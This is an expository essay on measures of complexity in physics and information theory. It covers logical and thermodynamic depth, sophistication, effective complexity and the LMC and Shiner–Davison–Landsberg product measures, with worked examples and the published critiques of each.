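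The choice between serial and parallel time can reverse a ranking. Suppose object A results from a million independent calculations of a million steps each, and object B from a single chain of a billion steps that must run in order. On a serial computer, A has a depth of 10¹² and B has 10⁹, so A is deeper. On a computer with enough parallel processors, A has a depth of 10⁶ and B still has 10⁹, so B is deeper. *Natural Complexity, Computational Complexity and Depth* (2011) treats parallel depth as closely related to logical depth but warns that serial and parallel time behave rather differently as measures of complexity in nature. Kolmogorov complexity has no comparable problem, because changing the computer shifts it by at most a constant.

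Like Kolmogorov complexity, logical depth is uncomputable. One can prove that a deep string is deep, though this takes exponential effort. One can't prove that a shallow string is shallow, because a string that looks like coin tosses might be the output of a short program that runs for a very long time. Bennett still thought depth was useful, because one can prove theorems about how much depth a known process can generate. For example, if a computer can simulate the process in t steps, the slow-growth law implies that the result is unlikely to be much deeper than t. Lower limits on depth are harder to prove, because one must show that no equally simple cause could have produced the same result faster.

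### Thermodynamic depth

In *Complexity as Thermodynamic Depth*, Lloyd and Pagels (1988) proposed a measure that avoids computers and that physicists could calculate from measurements. In a passage that Crutchfield and Shalizi quote, they argue that "complexity must be a function of the process" that brought an object into existence, and they say their quantity measures "how hard it is to put something together".

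An instrument never registers the exact microscopic state of a physical system. It registers one of a limited number of macroscopic states, each of which covers many microscopic ones. Let S₀ be the present macroscopic state and S₋₁, S₋₂ and so on the earlier ones. For histories of L states, including the present one, the thermodynamic depth is

D(L) = H(S₋₍L₋₁₎, …, S₋₁ | S₀).

This is the average number of bits that someone who knows only the present state would need to identify the history. (The original definition also includes Boltzmann's constant, which converts bits into units of thermodynamic entropy.) A state that 1,024 equally likely histories lead to has a depth of 10 bits, and a state with only one possible history has a depth of zero.

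The formula is based on the idea that a state is harder to assemble when the process that led to it had to exclude a wider range of alternatives. According to Wiesner and Ladyman, Lloyd and Pagels also wanted a system together with a copy of itself to be not much more complex than the system alone. The formula meets this requirement because, once the history of the original is known, a copy made in one reliable step adds almost no uncertainty. A second system with its own independent history would double the depth.

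Lloyd and Pagels argued that salt crystals, black holes and gases at thermal equilibrium are shallow, while the self-assembly of protein complexes is deep. They based these arguments on a second expression for depth, the difference between a coarse-grained and a fine-grained entropy, which is valid under certain assumptions of statistical mechanics. They also stated that depth is zero for completely random processes. In a 1988 comment in *Nature*, quoted in *Complexity Measures*, the physicist Rolf Landauer called the proposal one of the few in the area that was "not conspicuously vacuous".

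### Why the depth grows at the entropy rate

Ten years later, Crutchfield and Shalizi showed that the definition does not do what Lloyd and Pagels claimed for it. The proof takes two lines. As before, let H(L) be the entropy of a block of L consecutive states. The uncertainty about the history given the present is the uncertainty about both together minus the uncertainty about the present:

D(L) = H(L) − H(1).

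Extending the history by one step therefore increases the depth by

D(L) − D(L − 1) = H(L) − H(L − 1).

As L grows, the right-hand side tends to the entropy rate, h. Crutchfield and Shalizi call this limit the "dive" and conclude that thermodynamic depth measures only how random the sequence of macroscopic states is.

Their simplest example has three states, A, B and C. At every step the system moves to one of the three, possibly the one it is already in, with equal probability. The system is as random as a three-state system can be, yet its depth grows by log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, with every step. The table compares it with sequences from the earlier sections, using histories of 100 symbols and treating each symbol as a macroscopic state.

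| Sequence | Excess entropy | Statistical complexity | Thermodynamic depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sticky, 0.9 | 0.53 | 1 | 46.4 |
| Golden mean | 0.252 | 0.918 | 66.0 |
| Even | 0.918 | 0.918 | 66.7 |
| Fair coin | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| Three random states | 0 | 0 | 156.9 |

Structure does have a small effect. For long blocks, H(L) approaches E + hL, so the depth approaches hL + E − H(1). The golden mean and even processes have the same h and H(1), so their depths differ by 0.67 bits, the difference in E. But this difference stays fixed as hL grows.

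One could object that a protein has a beginning and is not an endless process with stable statistics, so its total depth might be more informative than a long-run rate. Crutchfield and Shalizi prefer the rate because the total depends on when one judges the process to have started, which can be hard to decide. They also took the assumption of stable statistics from Lloyd and Pagels. The claim about random processes still fails if total depth is used, because a finite record of 100 coin tosses has a depth of 99 bits.

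### Merging and splitting states

According to Crutchfield and Shalizi, Lloyd and Pagels could still find random systems shallow because they chose macroscopic states that gave this result in each example. Lloyd and Pagels gave no general rule for choosing these states. They themselves explained how a poor choice of measurements can make a system at equilibrium quite deep. Landauer had raised related concerns in his comment.

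Without such a rule, the depth can take any value from zero upwards. Merging all the states into one leaves only one possible history, so the depth is zero. Splitting states increases the depth. For example, suppose a system that never changes has its single state split into 1,024 labels and receives one of them at random at each step. Its depth then grows by 10 bits per step, or by 20 bits per step with 2²⁰ labels.

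This choice can change the result by more than any fixed constant, unlike the choice of computer in Kolmogorov complexity. Choosing the simplest set of states doesn't help either, because the simplest set always merges all the states into one.

### Repair by causal states

Crutchfield and Shalizi proposed calculating depth from causal states, which are groups of pasts that lead to the same forecast. This rules out arbitrary splitting, because two pasts with the same forecast must share a state. It also rules out any merging that would make forecasts worse. The random three-state system's past never helps to predict its future, so the system has only one causal state and its depth falls to zero.

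They also proved that no other set of states that forecasts equally well gives a lower rate of deepening than the causal states do. Any such set only subdivides the causal states, so the sequence of finer states determines the sequence of causal states, which therefore cannot be more random.

The repaired measure has a definite value for a given set of observations, but that value still depends on the instrument. In one example, a number x between 0 and 1 is repeatedly replaced with 4x(1 − x), and an instrument records only whether x is above or below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the record is equivalent to coin tosses, so there is one causal state and the repaired depth is zero. Moving the threshold to about 0.854 produces infinitely many causal states, a statistical complexity of 2.71 bits, and a repaired depth that grows by 0.68 bits per step.

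Crutchfield and Shalizi say that the repair recovers the features that Lloyd and Pagels claimed for depth, but the sticky sequence suggests that it does so only in part. The sequence's causal state is its last symbol, so the sequence of causal states is as random as the sequence itself. For sequences of this kind, the repaired depth therefore still grows at the entropy rate, which is 0.47 bits per step when the probability of a repeat is 0.9 and 0.9997 bits when it is 0.51. The only exception is at exactly 0.5, where the sequence is perfectly random and the growth rate drops to zero, as the statistical complexity does.

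### Lloyd's later use of the idea

Lloyd still uses thermodynamic depth. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) define it as negentropy, the difference between a system's maximum possible entropy and its actual entropy. They do not cite the 1998 critique. Their definition resembles the entropy difference that Lloyd and Pagels used for their physical examples. It does not involve a sequence of macroscopic states, so the proof about growth rates does not apply to it directly.

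A gas at equilibrium has maximum entropy, so its negentropy is zero. A 1,000-bit memory known to contain only zeros has a negentropy of 1,000 bits, the highest possible value for its size. This suits Reilly and Lloyd's purpose, which is to measure the blank memory available for a computation. But negentropy is a poor measure of how hard the contents were to produce, and the memory's high value conflicts with the original aim that totally ordered systems should be shallow.

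### Steps and alternatives

When the physicist Wojciech Zurek asked Bennett about Lloyd and Pagels's measure, Bennett replied that thermodynamic depth depends on an object's history, while logical depth depends only on its present state. As he understood thermodynamic depth, an igneous rock would have a large amount of it because so much energy dissipated while the rock formed. The rock's logical depth is small even if it contains evidence of its great age, because its history was uneventful and a short computation can reproduce its present state without going through that history.

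The opposite case follows from a thought experiment in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself*. Bennett imagines an Earth where a short deterministic program made every choice that chance made on ours. Its living things would have very little Kolmogorov complexity but about the same logical depth as ours, because producing them would take just as much computation. If the program and its starting point are treated as known, only one history is possible, so Lloyd and Pagels's original formula gives a thermodynamic depth of zero.

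A record of coin tosses is therefore deeper than this second Earth by the original formula for thermodynamic depth, but far shallower by logical depth. No rescaling can reconcile the two rankings, and they show that "hard to produce" had covered two different ideas. Bennett's measure reflects the number of steps production takes, while Lloyd and Pagels's reflects the number of alternatives it excludes, which is why theirs rises with every coin toss.

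Reilly and Lloyd describe a physical link between logical depth and thermodynamic depth, although they twice use "logical depth" for the quantity they elsewhere identify with thermodynamic depth. Every real computer makes errors, and correcting them uses up blank memory. If each step fails with a small probability ε, a computation of t steps needs at least about t·ε·log₂(1/ε) bits of blank memory. With one error per million steps, a computation of a trillion steps uses about 20 million bits. A noisy machine that produces a logically deep object must therefore use up a lot of negentropy, in the form of blank memory. But a process can use up just as much negentropy and produce a logically shallow object.

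## 1987–1996: Measures that separate pattern from noise

Logical depth gives coin tosses a low value because it counts steps instead of program length. Another approach is to measure length but count only part of the program. A two-part description consists of a model, which describes the string's regularities, and the data needed to pick the string out from everything else that fits the model. The length of the model measures pattern, and the length of the data measures noise. Kolmogorov sketched this idea in the 1970s, and it was later developed into two measures, sophistication and effective complexity.

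### Kolmogorov's structure function

*Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) explains two-part descriptions with a biased coin. Suppose a million tosses give 900,127 heads. The first part of the description gives the string's length and number of heads, which take about 20 bits each. The second part gives the string's position in an alphabetical list of all strings with that length and number of heads. The list has about 2^469,000 entries, so the position takes about 469,000 bits. For nearly all strings in the list, no description is much shorter than this one.

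The model here is a finite set of strings that contains x. Many sets contain x, and the table compares four of them, leaving out the fixed instructions that every program needs.

| Strings in the set | Bits for the model | Bits for the position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of a million tosses | 20 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,020 |
| Those with 900,127 heads | 40 | 469,000 | 469,040 |
| Those that also share x's first 100,000 tosses | 46,940 | 422,100 | 469,040 |
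| Only x | 469,040 | 0 | 469,040 |

The first model misses the bias and wastes more than half a million bits. The second, third and fourth tie for the lowest total, but the third and fourth include accidents of the tosses as if they were regularities. The second is the smallest model with that total. It contains the bias and treats everything about the order of heads and tails as noise.

Kolmogorov's structure function makes this comparison for every model size k. If K(S) is the Kolmogorov complexity of a set S and |S| is the number of strings in it, then

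H_k(x) = min log₂|S|, over all finite sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ k.

H_k(x) is the number of bits needed to locate x with the best model of at most k bits. It is not an entropy, despite the letter H. For the coin string, it falls from a million to 469,000 as k rises from 20 to 40. After that, each extra bit of model saves only one bit of position, which is always possible because one bit can specify which half of a set contains x. The total, k + H_k(x), cannot fall noticeably below K(x), because a two-part description is itself a program for x. The important value is therefore the smallest k at which the total reaches K(x), within some tolerance. Statisticians call a model of this size a minimal sufficient statistic.

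Kolmogorov presented the function at a conference in Tallinn in 1973. Semenov and colleagues' only first-hand record of the talk is a photograph of him at the blackboard. In a 1974 abstract, he used the function to separate two kinds of randomness. A string without a simple description is random "in the negative sense". It is also random in a positive sense if the one-for-one decline begins at a small k, as it does for the coin string, because a simple model then accounts for everything except noise.

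### Sophistication

A model can also be a program. In *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication* (1987), Koppel described sophistication as formalizing the amount of planning that went into a string. A year later, in a passage that Semenov and colleagues quote, he imagined an unknown source broadcasting the string and asked for "the minimal amount of intelligence we must attribute to that source".

Koppel worked with infinite strings. Antunes and colleagues use a simpler version for finite ones, in which a description consists of a program p and an input d. The sophistication of x with tolerance c is the length of the shortest p that meets three conditions:

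1. Given some input d, p prints x.
2. The lengths of p and d add up to at most K(x) + c.
3. p eventually stops on every possible input.

Without the third condition, p could be an interpreter that runs its input as a program, and d could be the shortest program for x. The pair's total length would be nearly minimal for every string, so every string would have the same tiny sophistication. The third condition excludes the interpreter because some of the programs it might receive never stop.

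For the biased coin, p can be a program that prints the string at position d in the list of strings with 900,127 heads. For a million fair tosses, p only has to copy its input. For a million zeros, p is a short loop and d is empty. Sophistication is therefore low for both random and ordered strings, as the one-hump criterion requires. But it depends on c, and later proofs showed that a small change in c can greatly change the sophistication of some strings.

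### Effective complexity

Lloyd and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann proposed effective complexity in 1996, using probability distributions as models. They later described an object's effective complexity in plain terms as "the length of a highly compressed description of its regularities", and claimed this measure comes closest to what people usually mean by complexity. In *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) turned the proposal into an exact definition with three parts.

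The first is the total information of a distribution E,

Σ(E) = K(E) + H(E).

Here K(E) is the length of the shortest program that calculates the probabilities in E, and H(E) is the Shannon entropy. A good explanation of some data should be simple, which keeps K(E) low. It should also favour some outcomes over others, which keeps H(E) low.

The second part requires x to be typical of E. A long series of coin tosses almost always has a probability close to 2^−H(E). Ay and colleagues therefore require E(x) ≥ 2^(−H(E)(1+δ)), where δ is a small tolerance.

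The third part is the choice of a single model. The model must be a distribution E that x is typical of, and its total information must be at most K(x) + Δ, where Δ is a second tolerance. The effective complexity of x is the lowest K(E) among the distributions that meet both conditions, and the chosen model is the distribution that has it.

For the coin string, a suitable E is a million independent tosses with a 0.900127 probability of heads. Specifying the number of tosses and the bias takes about 40 bits, and H(E) is about 469,000 bits. The string has a probability of about 2^−469,000, so it is typical of E, and the total is close to K(x). The effective complexity is about 40 bits plus some fixed instructions. As with the sets, the model includes the bias but leaves the sequence as noise.

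Removing either requirement would make the measure trivial. Without typicality, a distribution that always produces a million zeros would count as a model of x, since its total information is tiny. Without the limit on total information, the uniform distribution over all million-bit strings would count as a model of any of them, because each is typical of it.

The limit is also close to the lowest possible total. Given E, one can encode x in about −log₂ E(x) bits, so K(x) is at most K(E) − log₂ E(x), plus a constant. If δ is zero, typicality means that −log₂ E(x) is at most H(E), so K(x) is at most K(E) + H(E), plus a constant.

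Ay and colleagues also had to define what counts as a description of E, because they found a distribution whose probabilities a program can calculate but whose entropy no program can. Their K(E) is therefore the length of a program that calculates both the probabilities and the entropy.

### Random strings and effectively complex strings

Ay and colleagues used this definition to prove that random strings have low effective complexity. Suppose x is a string of n coin tosses that no program compresses by more than a few bits. The uniform distribution over all strings of length n has an entropy of n bits and takes about log₂ n bits to describe, so its total information is close to K(x). If Δ is slightly larger than the few bits of compression, the effective complexity of x is at most log₂ n plus smaller terms, which is about 20 bits for a million tosses.

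Because most strings are random in this sense, it was not obvious that any string has high effective complexity. Ay and colleagues proved that for every length n there is a string with an effective complexity of at least

(1 − δ)n − (1 + 2δ) log₂ n,

minus smaller terms. If n is a million and δ is 0.01, this is about 990,000 bits.

Their proof uses strings that Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Algorithmic Statistics*, call absolutely non-stochastic. These rare strings have no adequate model simpler than themselves. Such a string is atypical of every simple set that contains it, because it takes far fewer bits to pick out than most other members. Ay and colleagues showed that one can replace the best distribution for a string with a set that is about as simple and of which the string is nearly typical. An absolutely non-stochastic string with low effective complexity would therefore be nearly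 typical of a simple set, which is a contradiction.

Such strings may not occur outside mathematics. Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, considers how much shorter a string's description would become given a record of which programs eventually stop. Apart from logarithmic terms, the simplest sufficient model is no larger than this saving. A random process with a short program has a probability of at most about 2⁻ᵐ of producing a string whose saving is much more than m bits. Epstein also relies on Leonid Levin's Independence Postulate, an assumption about the physical world which implies that no string in nature has more than a negligible saving. If the postulate is true, every string that anyone will ever collect, including genomes and novels, has an effective complexity close to zero.

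This happens because one uninformative model can fit all of them. Suppose the shortest program for a novel has a million bits and stops within a trillion steps. Take the set of all strings that programs of up to a million bits print within a trillion steps. This set contains the novel, takes only a few dozen bits to specify, and has fewer than 2^1,000,001 members. The two-part description is therefore about as short as possible, but its model contains nothing about language or plot. The same set would work just as well as a model of a genome that compresses to a million bits. Ay and colleagues use sets of this kind in a proof that links high effective complexity to logical depth.

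According to Antunes and colleagues, Gell-Mann and Lloyd suggested limiting the running time of the program for the distribution. A strict enough limit would rule out the set in the example, because listing its members requires running about 2^1,000,001 programs. Epstein concludes more broadly that nobody can separate a string into model and noise without "substantial limitations" on which models are allowed.

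### The choice of regularities

Philosophers have objected that a string has no unique effective complexity. In the coin example, three of the four models in the table have the same total length, so we cannot choose between them by total length alone. Choosing the smallest model gives an effective complexity of 40 bits, while choosing the largest gives 469,040 bits, which is about the string's Kolmogorov complexity. Counting the first 100,000 tosses as pattern gives 46,940 bits, and other choices give other values in between.

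With empirical data, what counts as pattern also depends on what investigators want to know. A harbour pilot reading a record of sea levels counts the tides as pattern and can ignore a rise of a few millimetres a year. A climate scientist may count the slow rise as pattern and average out the tides. They would assign different effective complexities to the same record, and both would be correct.

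One reply is that the smallest model is the natural choice because it leaves out accidents. This rule does give a unique value once δ, Δ and the universal computer are fixed. But without limits on the models, it also gives novels and genomes almost no complexity if Levin's postulate is true. Anyone who defends the measure this way has to give up the claim that it matches the ordinary meaning of "complexity".

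Gell-Mann and Lloyd accepted that effective complexity depends on context. Their definition separates regularities from features that are "treated as random or incidental", so different people may treat the same feature differently. They can still claim that the value is unique within a given context, but it is then a property of the object and the context together. *Two problems for sophistication* is more pessimistic, concluding that many existing measures of this kind are unsound and that an objective measure of sophistication may be impossible.

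### Constraints on the model

According to Ay and colleagues, Gell-Mann and Lloyd also pointed out that it is often useful to restrict which distributions count as models. Ay and colleagues give two reasons. A physicist might consider the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, important and accept only theories that predict a value close to the actual one, about 1/137. An experimenter might already know the temperature and total energy of a container of gas and accept only distributions that agree with them.

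A constraint can raise the effective complexity but cannot lower it, because it leaves fewer distributions to minimize over. Suppose someone learns that the first 1,000 tosses of the coin string are a coded message and requires every model to reproduce them. The model must then contain those tosses, so the effective complexity rises from about 40 bits to about 510, and the noise shrinks by the same amount.

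Constraints therefore let an investigator count the regularities that matter to them and exclude uninformative models. Constraints need not make random strings look complex. Ay and colleagues proved that, for constraints that satisfy some technical conditions, the upper limit on the complexity of a random string that passes the constraint rises only by the length of the program that checks it. Restricting the models can also make the calculation practical. Statisticians who use the minimum description length principle choose the model that gives the shortest two-part description, but consider only a limited class of models with codes that are easy to calculate. Epstein points out that their method is computable and has many practical applications.

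When the class of models is restricted, regularities outside it no longer count. For example, a short program prints the first million binary digits of π, so their K(x) is small. But if the class allows only models in which each digit depends at most on the one before it, the best model is a fair coin, with a total information of about a million bits. No allowed distribution has a total information within a small Δ of K(x), so the formal definition makes the effective complexity infinite. Comparing each model's total with the best total in the class, instead of with K(x), would avoid this, but it would give the digits of π an effective complexity of about 20 bits, the same as a million coin tosses.

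## 1995–2001: The dispute over what a complexity measure must do

By the mid-1990s, researchers had built complexity measures from the memory needed for forecasting, running times and two-part descriptions. These measures had little in common, except that researchers usually wanted them to be low for both crystals and coin tosses. Two groups, one in 1995 and one in 1999, took a shortcut by writing down a simple formula that is low for both order and randomness and using it as the measure. Their critics asked whether being low at both extremes and higher in between is enough to define complexity.

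### Entropy times disequilibrium

López-Ruiz, Mancini and Calbet proposed the first of these formulas in 1995. Suppose a system has N possible states with probabilities p₁, …, p_N. Its disequilibrium, D, measures how far these probabilities are from being equal:

D = Σ (p_i − 1/N)².

The complexity is the product C = H·D, where H is the Shannon entropy and D is the sum of the squared differences between each state's probability and the probability it would have if all states were equally likely. A perfect crystal is almost always in one state, so H and therefore C are close to zero. An isolated ideal gas is equally likely to be in any of its states, so D and therefore C are zero. For a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, H is 0.47 bits, D is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, and C is 0.15, close to the highest value possible for a single coin.

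López-Ruiz and colleagues tested the measure, C, on the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x with αx(1 − x). Just below α = 3.8284 the map is chaotic, with irregular bursts, and just above it the map settles into a cycle of three numbers. They regarded the map's behavior as extremely complex as α approaches this threshold from below. To calculate C, they recorded each x as 0 or 1 and treated blocks of these digits as the system's states. C rose steeply as α approached the threshold and dropped to zero beyond it.

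They did not claim that a system has a single true value of C. A computer chip can be described as a tangle of circuits at one scale and as a black box with an ordered set of pins at another. Each description has its own list of states, and therefore its own value of C.

### What happens in large systems

Feldman and Crutchfield examined how C changes as a system grows. For L independent tosses of a coin with a probability p of heads, Feldman and Crutchfield derived

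C = L·H·[(1 − 2p + 2p²)ᴸ − 2⁻ᴸ],

where H is the entropy of one toss. With p = 0.9, C is 0.15 for one toss, 0.60 for three, 0.81 for six and 0.18 for twenty. For a hundred tosses it is about one ten-millionth. Feldman and Crutchfield thought that C should be zero for any number of independent tosses, because they have no structure. If it is not zero, they argued, six coins should at least be twice as complex as three.

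They then proved that C vanishes in the large-system limit for all regular Markov chains. These are processes in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones and, after enough steps, any state can follow any other. The proof works by expanding the square in D, which gives

D = Σ p_i² − 1/N.

The sum is the probability that two independent runs of the process produce the same sequence. For a regular Markov chain, this probability shrinks exponentially with sequence length, while H grows only linearly, so their product tends to zero.

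A rougher argument gives the same result for the golden mean and even processes. The sum of the squared probabilities cannot exceed the largest probability. For sequences of 40 symbols in both processes, every sequence has a probability below one in a million and H is about 27 bits, so C is below 0.00003. The theorem also covers every one-dimensional chain of magnets whose interactions have finite range and strength. The structure of these chains changes considerably with temperature, and Feldman and Crutchfield wanted a complexity measure to reflect those changes.

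The theorem does not cover periodic sequences. If a sequence repeats with period P and has a random starting point, H is log₂ P and D tends to 1/P, so C tends to (log₂ P)/P. This limit is 0.5 for period 2 and 0.006 for period 1729. Feldman and Crutchfield describe C as zero for all such sequences, which is correct if H is divided by its maximum, as López-Ruiz and colleagues did in some of their calculations. Neither version of C reflects the extra memory that a longer cycle requires.

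Even if C is meant only for finite systems at a chosen scale, the systems that score highest at large scales are peculiar. Feldman and Crutchfield cite a result by Anteneodo and Plastino, who found that C is largest when one state has a probability of 2/3 and all the others are equally likely. With H divided by its maximum, the product then tends to 1/3 × 4/9 = 4/27, or about 0.15. For long binary sequences, this describes a source that produces one particular string two-thirds of the time and a random string otherwise.

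### A repair that leaves only randomness

Feldman and Crutchfield traced the trouble to D, which never exceeds 1 however large the system is. They replaced it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution, which grows with the system. For L binary symbols this divergence is L − H(L), so the new product is H(L)·[L − H(L)]. Dividing by L² and letting L grow gives

h(1 − h).

The revised measure, h(1 − h), no longer vanishes for regular Markov chains, but it depends only on the entropy rate h. For example, tosses of a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time have an entropy rate of 0.47, as does a sticky sequence that repeats its last symbol 90 percent of the time, so h(1 − h) is 0.25 for both. Yet the coin's excess entropy is zero and the sticky sequence's is 0.53 bits. Feldman and Crutchfield called this dependence "over-universal" and concluded that neither version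 of the measure may be of much use for measuring the complexity of a physical system.

López-Ruiz and colleagues were still presenting the original product in 2010, despite the criticism. *LMC and SDL Complexity Measures*, which applies product measures to time series, acknowledges the objections and describes the new divergence term as a correction that Feldman and Crutchfield proposed. They did propose it, but they also rejected the result.

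### Disorder times order

Shiner, Davison and Landsberg introduced the second product in 1999 and defended it in *Response to Comments on "Simple Measure for Complexity"*. They define disorder as Δ = S/S_max, the ratio of a system's entropy to its maximum entropy, and order as 1 − Δ. Their measure is

Γ = Δᵅ(1 − Δ)ᵝ,

where α and β are constants that the user chooses. For a long binary sequence, if S_max is the entropy of fair coin tosses and both constants are 1, Γ is h(1 − h). The two product measures therefore coincide once Feldman and Crutchfield's repair is made. This agreement is poor evidence that either measures complexity, because both formulas multiply a quantity that is zero for order by one that is zero for randomness.

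When α and β are both positive, Γ always has one hump, with its peak at Δ = α/(α + β). The choice of constants can reverse a ranking. Processes with entropy rates of 0.25 and 0.75 are equally complex if α = β, but the first is more complex if α = 1 and β = 3, and the second if α = 3 and β = 1. All of these versions satisfy the one-hump criterion, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

Crutchfield, Feldman and Shalizi (1999), in *Comment on "Simple Measure for Complexity"*, repeated the charge of over-universality and added two others. They took S_max to be the system's entropy at thermal equilibrium, which makes Γ zero for everything at equilibrium, even though a liquid crystal at equilibrium has far more structure than a gas at equilibrium. They also described a collection of non-interacting magnets, pumped so that unusually many are in their higher-energy state. The magnets are out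 of equilibrium, so their Γ is positive, although they remain completely uncorrelated.

Shiner and colleagues answered that S_max need not be the equilibrium entropy, and that a system can have different maximum entropies for different questions. For the pumped magnets, they would set S_max to the highest entropy possible with the same number of magnets and net magnetization. The magnets already have this entropy, so Γ is zero. They called the charge of over-universality "rather superficial", because a Γ calculated from one kind of disorder can vary in many ways with another kind.

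The binary sequences show that this reply has some force. If α = β = 1 and S_max is the highest entropy possible for the observed frequency of each symbol, the biased coin's Γ falls from 0.25 to zero because its entropy equals S_max, while the sticky sequence's Γ stays at 0.25. The golden mean and even processes still tie at 0.20, because 0s are equally common in both. If S_max is instead the highest entropy possible for the observed frequencies of pairs of symbols, the golden mean process has a Γ of zero and the even process has a Γ of 0.18.

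But these choices of S_max are the uncertainty about a symbol for someone who has seen no earlier symbols, or only one. The excess entropy adds up the differences between such uncertainties and h for every number of earlier symbols, so working through the possible choices of S_max gives the terms of that sum one at a time.

Shiner and colleagues also defended Γ as practical, because it requires much less information to calculate than excess entropy or statistical complexity. They said they were not claiming that it was universal, and they recommended examining several measures of a system. They wrote that "there are many useful roles for complexity measures" and that various approaches are needed until a consensus arises. They were content for anyone who disliked their use of the word "complexity" to call the formula the "lambda-function" instead. That answers most of the criticism, but only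 by giving up the claim that the formula makes an existing concept precise.

### Tests at critical points

Sole and Luque, in *Statistical Measures of Complexity for Strongly Interacting Systems*, tested the products on systems with a critical point, where a small change in conditions tips the system from order to disorder. They expected complexity to be highest at the critical point, which is a further requirement because the one-hump criterion does not specify where the peak should be.

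Their first system was the two-dimensional Ising model, a grid of small magnets that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. At the critical temperature, fluctuations appear at all scales. López-Ruiz and colleagues' product, when calculated from the states of single magnets, peaked at this temperature but fell almost to zero just above it, although neighbouring magnets were still correlated. Calculating it from pairs of neighbours solved this problem.

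The second test used random Boolean networks, in which each of 250 switches turns on or off at every step according to a random rule that depends on three other switches. The critical point occurs when a rule's probability of giving "on" is 0.79, but both the single-switch and two-switch versions of the product peaked at about 0.69.

Shiner and colleagues' measure, Γ, has a different problem in these networks. It is calculated from the entropy, which depends only on the probability of "on", so changing the number of inputs per switch moves the critical point but leaves Γ unchanged. One can always choose α and β so that Γ peaks at the critical point, with α/(α + β) equal to 0.74 for three inputs per switch and 0.60 for four. But this requires knowing the critical point beforehand, so the peak can't be used to find it.

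Sole and Luque preferred a measure of how far neighbouring units are from being independent, Σ(p_ij − p_i p_j)², where p_ij is the probability that one unit is in state i and its neighbour in state j. It peaked at the critical point in both systems because it compares the units' joint behaviour with their separate behaviour. The one-hump criterion cannot explain this success, since this measure also vanishes for complete order and complete randomness.

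A later attempt to repair Γ also added information about the system. In *Comment on the Shiner-Davison-Landsberg Measure*, Stoop, Kern and colleagues pointed out that Γ uses only two points on a curve describing how a system's behaviour fluctuates. Systems with very different curves can share those two points, and some are much harder to predict than others. Stoop and colleagues therefore integrated an order-times-disorder product over the whole curve. This removed the over-universality, but they left open whether the new product has any deeper significance.

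### Five processes and four rankings

The table compares five binary processes. The first column of numbers gives the growth rate of thermodynamic depth if each symbol counts as one macroscopic state.

| Process | h | E | C_mu | h(1 − h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Period two | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Golden mean | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Even | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.22 |

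Each of the four columns ranks the processes differently. The fair coin ranks first by h and last, or joint last, by the other three measures. The period-two sequence ranks first by E and C_mu but joint last by h(1 − h). E and C_mu differ only over the golden mean and even processes, which tie by C_mu but are far apart by E. This is a milder disagreement than the one over the sticky and even processes, which some other pairs of measures rank in opposite orders.

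E, C_mu and h(1 − h) all give zero to the constant sequence and the fair coin, the two cases the one-hump criterion was designed for. They differ on the other three. If we rejected E and C_mu because they can be positive when h = 0, only h(1 − h) would remain, and it gives the golden mean process and the even process the same value.

Feldman and Crutchfield noted that physics already has many functions with a single peak. In many systems, for example, magnetic susceptibility and the distance over which parts are correlated both vanish at very low and very high temperatures. They saw no reason to invent a new statistic if vanishing at both extremes was the only requirement. They suggested asking what a measure quantifies and which questions it should help answer.

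The table is weaker evidence against a single concept of complexity than it would be if its four measures were independent. The last column is calculated from the first, and E and C_mu both measure memory. Also, few people would now propose h, or the growth rate of thermodynamic depth, as a measure of structure.

### What the proliferation means

By then there were enough measures that researchers had started classifying them. Wackerbauer, Witt and colleagues (1994), in *A Comparative Classification of Complexity Measures*, sorted measures by how they divide up a system's possible states and by whether they describe structure or dynamics, then compared which kinds of behaviour in the logistic map each measure could detect. Others thought that having so many measures was a bad sign.

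The harshest verdict is Landauer's phrase "conspicuously vacuous", although he used it in 1988 to praise thermodynamic depth as an exception. Shalizi applies the phrase to most complexity measures in his lecture slides. In *Complexity Measures*, he complains more specifically that these quantities are almost never related to any other variable, and so form no part of a theory of when or how things become complex. He lists questions that a good measure might answer, such as whether humans are more complex than whales and whether any organism is more complex than a hurricane. E and C_mu do better than h(1 − h) by this standard because they quantify the memory that forecasting needs.

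In *From Complexity to Perplexity*, published in *Scientific American*, Horgan (1995) asked whether science could achieve a unified theory of complex systems. He reported that even some researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for such work, were sceptical. According to the online essay *Definition of Complexity*, his article mentions 31 definitions of complexity and the lack of a unified theory.

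The number comes from a talk by Lloyd, "31 Measures of Complexity", named after an ice-cream company's 31 flavours. According to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 249*, Lloyd collected the measures during a month in a library basement at MIT and thinks there were considerably more than 31. Such a count is hard to interpret because it can include several names for one quantity, as with excess entropy, and measures that were never rivals, such as the number of operations a computer program needs.

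Lloyd's *Measures of Complexity* (2001) lists many such measures. He viewed them more favourably than Horgan did, as variations on a few themes. In the interview he describes thermodynamic depth as a physical analogue of logical depth, and effective complexity as a combination of physical entropy and Kolmogorov complexity. He also says that almost every field has measures that work well for it, and doubts that a single number is the right goal for something like a bacterium's metabolism.

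However, measures with related themes do not necessarily give related values. Lloyd says that logical and thermodynamic depth are essentially the same where they overlap, but their original definitions give different results for coin tosses. *Complexity is Just a Word!* says the list "produced no blinding insight". It argues that a wine, a personality and a machine are each complex in a different way, and that these differences matter at least as much as what they share.

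### Complexity as several features

Wiesner and Ladyman later built on this plurality by describing complexity as a collection of features that researchers can measure separately. Five are conditions for complexity: many elements, many interactions, disorder, feedback, and openness to the environment, which keeps the system out of equilibrium. The others are products of these conditions, including self-organization, nested structure, modularity and memory. A complex system must have all the conditions and at least one of the products. A single number can be a good measure of one feature but cannot represent the whole collection.

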